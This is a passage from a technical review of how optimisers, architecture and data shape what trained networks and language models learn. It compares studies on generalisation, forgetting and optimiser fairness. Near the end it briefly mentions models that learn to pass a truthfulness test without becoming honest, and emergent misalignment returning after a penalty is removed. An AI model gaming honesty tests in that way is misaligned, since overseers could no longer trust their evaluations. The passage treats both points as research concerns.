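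Pascanu and colleagues suggest that large networks generalise well partly because gradient descent stops near its small starting weights. Guess and check has no tendency to stay near a starting point, yet it still found networks that generalise, which counts somewhat against this argument.

Two other studies also suggest that the choice of optimiser isn't the main reason networks generalise. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image network generalised far better than a linear model when trained with each of 13 methods, 11 of them gradient-based. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often SGD reaches a particular function with how likely that function is among random networks that fit the same training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and both favoured simple functions. The paper concludes that SGD isn't the primary source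 of inductive bias, and treats differences between optimisers as a second-order effect.

The likely reason is that simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights. If later neurons don't use a neuron's output, its incoming weights can take almost any value without changing the function. A large network can therefore compute the same function as a small one with an enormous number of different weight settings, while fewer settings produce a complicated function that uses every neuron.

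Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a theorem about ReLU networks. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d explains the data. Choose a larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples and whose weights stay within a fixed range. With high probability, its error rate on new data is at most about

w × d × W × D / n

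apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to W, whereas the number of weights in a deep network grows with the square of W, so choosing an unnecessarily large network does less harm than one might expect. Even when some training labels are wrong, a version of the result still holds. Nobody could actually run this method on a large network, but it shows that an architecture can favour good functions without help from the optimiser.

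Not every architecture makes some predictions more common than others. In the two-weight model, the perfect fits with both weights between −10 and 10 have values of w₁ spread evenly across that range, so one chosen at random could predict anything from −10 to 10 for the input (1, 0). The model has no spare neurons to skew the predictions, so any preference has to come from the learning algorithm.

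Guess and check is also practical only for small datasets. If random weights classified each example correctly half the time, independently, the method would need about a million tries to fit 20 examples and about 10³⁰ to fit 100. Chiang and colleagues could therefore test these methods mainly on small datasets, which might not show differences that need more data to appear.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that the algorithm can override a good architecture. They trained the same image classifier, ResNet-9, from random starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, training accuracy was always above 99.5%, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs barely changed the difference. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, test accuracy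 varied by only 4 to 5 points.

But the difference disappeared with well-tuned SGD, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and varied training images. Test accuracy was then 94.2% whatever the starting size. So a poor learning algorithm can keep a network well below the accuracy its architecture allows. Once the algorithm is good, further changes may add little, at least to ordinary accuracy.

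The random-search studies measure accuracy on new data of the same kind, so they do not settle whether algorithms can produce the other properties in this field. A network drawn at random from a continuous range has essentially no chance of having a weight that is exactly zero, and there is no reason to expect its knowledge of virology to sit in a removable block. Two optimisers can also produce models with similar average accuracy that perform very differently on rare groups, as SGD and Adam did on images with misleading backgrounds. The algorithm can therefore have only a secondary effect on average accuracy and still be the main influence on the property a designer wants.

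### Does data matter more in language models?

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what affects the relationship between a language model's loss on general text and its loss on downstream tasks, such as multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Using more than 6,000 saved models, they plotted loss on one kind of text or task against loss on another, which gave a smooth curve for each training setup. Changing the training data moved this curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokeniser, which splits text into pieces, moved it only slightly, and changing the optimiser's settings had almost no effect.

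The next table compares models with about 420 million weights after training on 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba is a state-space model, a very different architecture. "Text" is the average loss on five collections of general text, and "tasks" is the average loss on the right answers to five sets of questions.

| Training data | Llama, text | Llama, tasks | Mamba, text | Mamba, tasks |
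|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| The Pile (without copyrighted text) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 3.61 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. When both architectures use C4, their task losses differ by only 0.03. However, more than 80% of the gap between the two Llama models comes from MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, so its advantage there is unsurprising. The C4 model is slightly better on two of the other four tests.

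The evidence about optimisers is much thinner than the evidence about data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the learning rate, its schedule and the strength of weight decay. They also tried Adam alongside AdamW, but left out the Adam runs because most failed to converge. They didn't test SGD, Shampoo or Muon. Their result therefore mainly shows that ordinary changes to AdamW's settings don't move the curve.

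*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares 130-million-weight Mamba models trained with Muon and with AdamW. Their average accuracy on seven tasks differed by 0.3 points, and neither optimiser was consistently better. This fits the view that the optimiser matters little, but models this small score close to chance on several of the tasks, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

More unusual changes to the learning algorithm may have a larger effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite Saunshi and colleagues, who gradually added layers during training, starting each larger model from the layers of a smaller one. In the finished models, loss on text related to accuracy on tasks in a markedly different way. Mayilvahanan and colleagues accept that a new optimisation method could do the same, although they don't expect conventional settings to.

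The results also give no reason to prefer architecture over the algorithm, since replacing a transformer with Mamba barely changed the curve. A developer who wants good average performance on downstream tasks should probably work on the data first.

### Hand-designed biases or more data?

Pascanu and colleagues also discuss the objection that people shouldn't design biases by hand at all. Researchers may be wrong about which properties a good solution needs, and a model might find better solutions from data and experience alone.

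Pascanu and colleagues reply that training without any bias is impossible. Today's systems already have biases from choices researchers made, often without noticing, so it is better to understand these biases and use them deliberately. They admit that it is hard to decide what to prescribe and what to leave to learning.

They also argue that more data won't be enough. They draw on the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths's idea that people break large problems into parts because their time and memory are limited. Training a network only to minimise a loss does little to make it do the same, even though solutions built from reusable parts would help it adapt to new situations. For instance, it might learn a shortcut that adds numbers correctly only within some range instead of a procedure that works for all numbers.

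Some bias is unavoidable, but that doesn't show that a designed bias will work better than the usual one. Standard training has been refined through years of trial and error, and the special algorithms in the DomainBed comparison barely improved on it. The claim that more data can't produce reusable structure is also a prediction, which Pascanu and colleagues did not test experimentally. Gradient routing is a better example of a useful designed bias, because it removed more knowledge than filtering when many labels were missing.

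No amount of training data can distinguish between networks that give the same outputs, even if they differ in other ways. For example, rescaling the layers of a ReLU network, as Dinh and colleagues did, can make it far more sensitive to small changes in its weights without changing any output. If a developer cares about how a model responds to rounding, pruning or later fine-tuning, something other than the data has to determine which of these networks training produces.

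## Whether the effects are real, and whether they last at scale

The choice of learning algorithm can control a trained model's properties only if different algorithms really lead to different networks. Some reported differences between optimisers have disappeared under more careful comparison, and most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

### How a comparison can mislead

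The most common mistake is to tune one optimiser better than another. This can greatly exaggerate differences in speed, for example. *Sophia* (2023) reported that a new optimiser of that name trained language models twice as fast as AdamW, and papers on several later optimisers made similar claims. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and tuned each one separately. They found that a better learning rate alone could double the speed of a widely copied AdamW recipe. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times for the largest models.

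Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either. In these tests, the best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for Lion, which steps by the sign of an averaged gradient. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) notes that an optimiser's inventors know best how to tune it. This may explain why Lion's inventors found Lion better than AdamW, while Sophia's inventors found Lion slightly worse.

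The result can also depend on when training stops. Most runs end with a falling learning rate, and Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross during this phase, so an optimiser that was ahead halfway through could finish behind.

A third problem is comparing models that have learned different amounts, since a model that has learned less also has less to forget. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, the SGD-based runs forgot the least during fine-tuning, but the paper marks them as not comparable because they started from a clearly higher loss.

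A difference between two single runs may be chance. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* tested whether fine-tuning works better with the optimiser used in pretraining. The researchers pretrained models with seven different mixtures of AdamW and Muon updates, then fine-tuned each model with each of the seven mixtures, three times per pairing. They subtracted the average effect of each pretraining mixture and each fine-tuning mixture to isolate the effect of the pairing. For matched pairs, this effect ranged from −0.6 to +0.3 points on a set of benchmarks, about the size of the variation between seeds.

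In the same study, matching the optimisers seemed to help when the researchers continued pretraining at one fixed learning rate, but the benefit vanished once they tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimisers.

### Matching the loss first

A fairer test of whether an optimiser affects some property would have four steps:

1. Tune each optimiser separately, with the same effort.
2. Train several models with each, using different seeds.
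3. Compare models from complete runs that reached the same loss.
4. Measure the property, and check whether it differs more between optimisers than between seeds.

*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* shows why the third step matters. It studies a family of optimisers that divide each weight's average gradient by its average squared gradient raised to a power p. At p = 0 the optimiser resembles SGD with momentum, and at p = ½ it resembles Adam. At the same training loss, runs with different learning rates looked much alike, so the learning rate had mainly changed how far training had progressed. Runs with different values of p still divided their updates differently among the weights. This is partly because p directly sets how updates are divided, so its effect on the finished model still has to be measured.

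SAM reduces forgetting in later fine-tuning, but it might do so only by training more slowly, because models often forget more after very long pretraining. Watts and colleagues therefore compared SAM and AdamW models with the same pretraining loss, and required them to reach the same loss on the new task. The SAM models still forgot less.

### Same error, different functions

Two models can have equal errors and still make different predictions. Suppose the right answers to two questions are 0.35 and 0.45. One model predicts 0.3 and 0.5, and another predicts 0.4 and 0.4. Each model is wrong by 0.05 on both questions, but their predictions differ by 0.1 on each.

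*Same Error, Different Function* measures this kind of disagreement in models that forecast how much the prices of large American stocks will fluctuate the next day. The researchers combined four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), tuned each of the 12 combinations separately and trained each one 13 times. Average errors ranged only from 0.575 to 0.591 on a normalised scale, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations had no statistically significant difference in error. That doesn't prove the errors were equal, but 31 pairs passed a stricter test of equivalence with a tolerance of 0.005.

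They then measured the distance between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on 564,795 test observations. The next table gives the average distance between repeated runs of the same optimiser and between Adam runs and Muon runs. The ratio is the Adam-to-Muon distance divided by the mean of the two same-optimiser distances.

| Architecture | Adam–Adam | Muon–Muon | Adam–Muon | Ratio |
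|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.054 | 2.08 |
| Convolutional network | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 1.38 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 1.39 |
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.055 | 1.13 |

The ratio of 2.08 overstates the effect because Muon's runs were unusually consistent. The distance is only 1.35 times as large as the variation among Adam's runs alone.

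To control for chance, the researchers also started different optimisers from the same weights and gave them the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, models trained with different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as models from repeated runs of either optimiser. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7%.

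These differences could matter to an investor. Two feedforward networks led to portfolios with almost the same return for their risk, but one portfolio replaced 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%. No optimiser consistently led to less trading, however, so a designer can't use this result to choose one.

This is good evidence that optimisers can select different functions, but stock prices are a favourable case for finding such differences. They are so noisy that a simple linear formula had a lower error than any of the networks, and many functions fit such noisy data about equally well. The only one of the 12 comparisons that didn't show a difference was also the most relevant to language models. In it, transformers trained with Adam differed from those trained with Muon no more than repeated runs differed from each other.

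Some of the models also hadn't settled at a minimum. When the researchers continued training a feedforward network with a tenth of SGD's learning rate, its loss kept falling and its curvature in the steepest direction rose from about 29 to 85. Part of the difference between optimisers may therefore come from the step size at which training ended.

### Seeing the data only once

Much of the theory of implicit bias assumes that training passes over the same examples many times, until the model fits them perfectly, but language models are trained on most of their text only about once. Each batch is new, so reducing the loss on it also tends to improve predictions on other new text. A perfect fit is impossible, because the next word is often uncertain.

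In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether the random noise from small batches has the same effect on new data as on repeated data. With repeated data, smaller batches eventually gave better models, as earlier researchers had found. When the data were new or nearly so, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps, for two image networks and for GPT-2 Small. Small batches still saved computation in that setting, but had no other benefit.

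The noise might lead training to a different kind of solution, or it might only make progress along the same path less steady. Vyas and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation by starting a run with small batches and switching it to large ones. Its loss soon followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start. At equal loss, the switched model and a large-batch model also differed in the probabilities they assigned to possible answers by about as much as two large-batch models did.

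The experiment varied the batch size, and its results give a reason to doubt that theories based on noise, such as those in which random drift leads to flat minima, apply to single-pass training. It didn't vary the optimiser, so it doesn't test whether Adam and Muon reach different solutions.

*Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhao, Morwani and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) compared optimisers on language models with 150 million to 1.2 billion weights. Adam, Lion, Adafactor (a version of Adam that needs less memory) and Signum (sign descent with averaged gradients) all reached similar losses and were about equally sensitive to the learning rate. Only SGD did worse. But the four that performed alike are closely related, since Adam behaves much like sign descent, so they may also share a bias. The study didn't include Muon or Shampoo.

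In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the loss falls as data grows under seven optimisers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. They trained a single layer on fresh data to copy the choices of a fixed "teacher" layer, and tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data D. The best loss fell roughly in proportion to D^(−1/3) for all seven, so halving it took about eight times as much data.

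The explanation splits the loss into a part due to low confidence, which falls as the weights grow, and a part due to weights that point in the wrong direction. During training, the first part falls as (number of steps)^(−a) and the second as (number of steps)^(−b). The exponents a and b were about 0.35 and 0.33 for SGD, and 0.48 and 0.08 for Adam, so Adam raises confidence faster than SGD but corrects the weights' direction more slowly. In all seven cases 2a + b was close to 1, so the tuned exponent, which the theory gives as (2a + b)/3, is close to one third.

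An optimiser can still have a lasting advantage under this law. If its loss is 10% lower for any amount of data, it always needs 27% less data to reach a given loss, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. Lee and colleagues studied only a one-layer model without weight decay, so the law may not hold for transformers.

Most of these studies measure little except loss:

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured |
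|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Batch size | Loss and distance between predictions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Optimiser | Loss |
| Wen and colleagues | Optimiser | Loss and general benchmarks |
| Lee and colleagues | Optimiser, in a one-layer model | Loss |

They help someone choose an optimiser for speed, but they can't settle whether optimisers differ in how much a model forgets, how well it tolerates rounding or how it treats rare groups.

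Some evidence suggests that such differences can exist at equal loss even without repeated data. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could produce unlimited data and calculate the lowest possible loss. After models had almost reached that minimum, further training barely changed the loss but kept improving accuracy on other tasks. The researchers also added a training objective designed to make the model less useful for other tasks, and it worked without changing the loss. However, they didn't compare standard optimisers, and models of real text are not known to get this close to the lowest possible loss.

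In more practical experiments, Watts and colleagues found that SAM's advantage over AdamW in reducing forgetting grew as they increased the pretraining of a 60-million-weight model from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens. The advantage also didn't shrink as model size increased from 20 million to 150 million weights. SAM reduced forgetting even though it didn't improve the pretraining loss. The largest model they tested had about a billion weights.

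### Obstacles to designing for a property

A designer can count the zeros in a network and work out how an update rule will affect their number. There is no similar formula for honesty, because a false answer can come from ignorance or deception, and nobody knows how to calculate the difference from a model's weights. The designer would have to rely on a substitute, such as a test of truthfulness, and the model might learn to pass the test without becoming honest elsewhere. If a good test did exist, the designer could also train on its score with an ordinary optimiser.

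Even training for robustness relies on a substitute measure. Watts and colleagues call sharpness a proxy and say that finding a better predictor is a central open problem. With OLMo-2-1B, SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset and by 35% after instruction tuning, but it didn't help after fine-tuning on music.

A bias that improves one property can harm another. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers*, using more Muon updates in fine-tuning generally raised benchmark scores but made models forget more of their pretraining text. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, a larger p lowered an image classifier's loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones, which a designer might miss by looking only at the average.

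Any extra computation should also be compared with using the same computation to train longer. If the one-third law applied to language models, using SAM's extra computation to train on twice as much data instead would lower the avoidable part of the loss by about 21%. Using SAM only for the last tenth of training takes about as much extra computation as training on 10% more data, and that much more data would lower the avoidable loss by only 3%. But longer training can't always replace SAM, because beyond a certain point, further pretraining with AdamW made models forget more on several fine-tuning tasks.

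Finally, later training may undo the effect. Emergent misalignment, for example, soon returned once researchers removed the penalty that had suppressed it.

The choice of pretraining optimiser can have longer-lasting effects. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers* includes models with 1.2 billion weights pretrained on 193 billion tokens. After fine-tuning with AdamW, the model pretrained with Muon averaged 24.7 on the benchmarks, compared with 22.0 for the one pretrained with AdamW. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the Muon-pretrained model solved about 11% of problems on one test and the AdamW-pretrained one about 8%, whichever optimiser the researchers used for the reinforcement learning. But pretraining with Muon had also given a lower loss, so the Muon-pretrained model may simply have been better from the start. The researchers repeated only the later stages, so the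 results don't show how much two pretraining runs with the same optimiser would differ.

### Biases that come with a faster optimiser

Developers already make choices that change the biases of large models, though usually for other reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training most of the model with Muon because of its "faster convergence and improved training stability", and keeping AdamW for a few components, including the embeddings and the layer that predicts the next token. Dragutinović and colleagues cite this model as an example of Muon's rapid adoption and warn that researchers still don't understand the optimizer's biases well.

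Models trained with Muon learn strong and weak features together and, in some tests, tolerate rounding poorly. Their weights also differ measurably from those of models trained with AdamW. Liu and colleagues, who compared optimisers in pretraining and fine-tuning, measured how evenly each weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions. A score of 1 means that all the strength lies in one direction, and higher scores mean a more even spread. Their small language model averaged 115 after training with Muon and 66 after training with AdamW.

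These differences can appear in a finished model without anyone intending them. To find out whether DeepSeek-V4 has them, someone would need to train a second version with AdamW to the same loss, which few organisations could afford.
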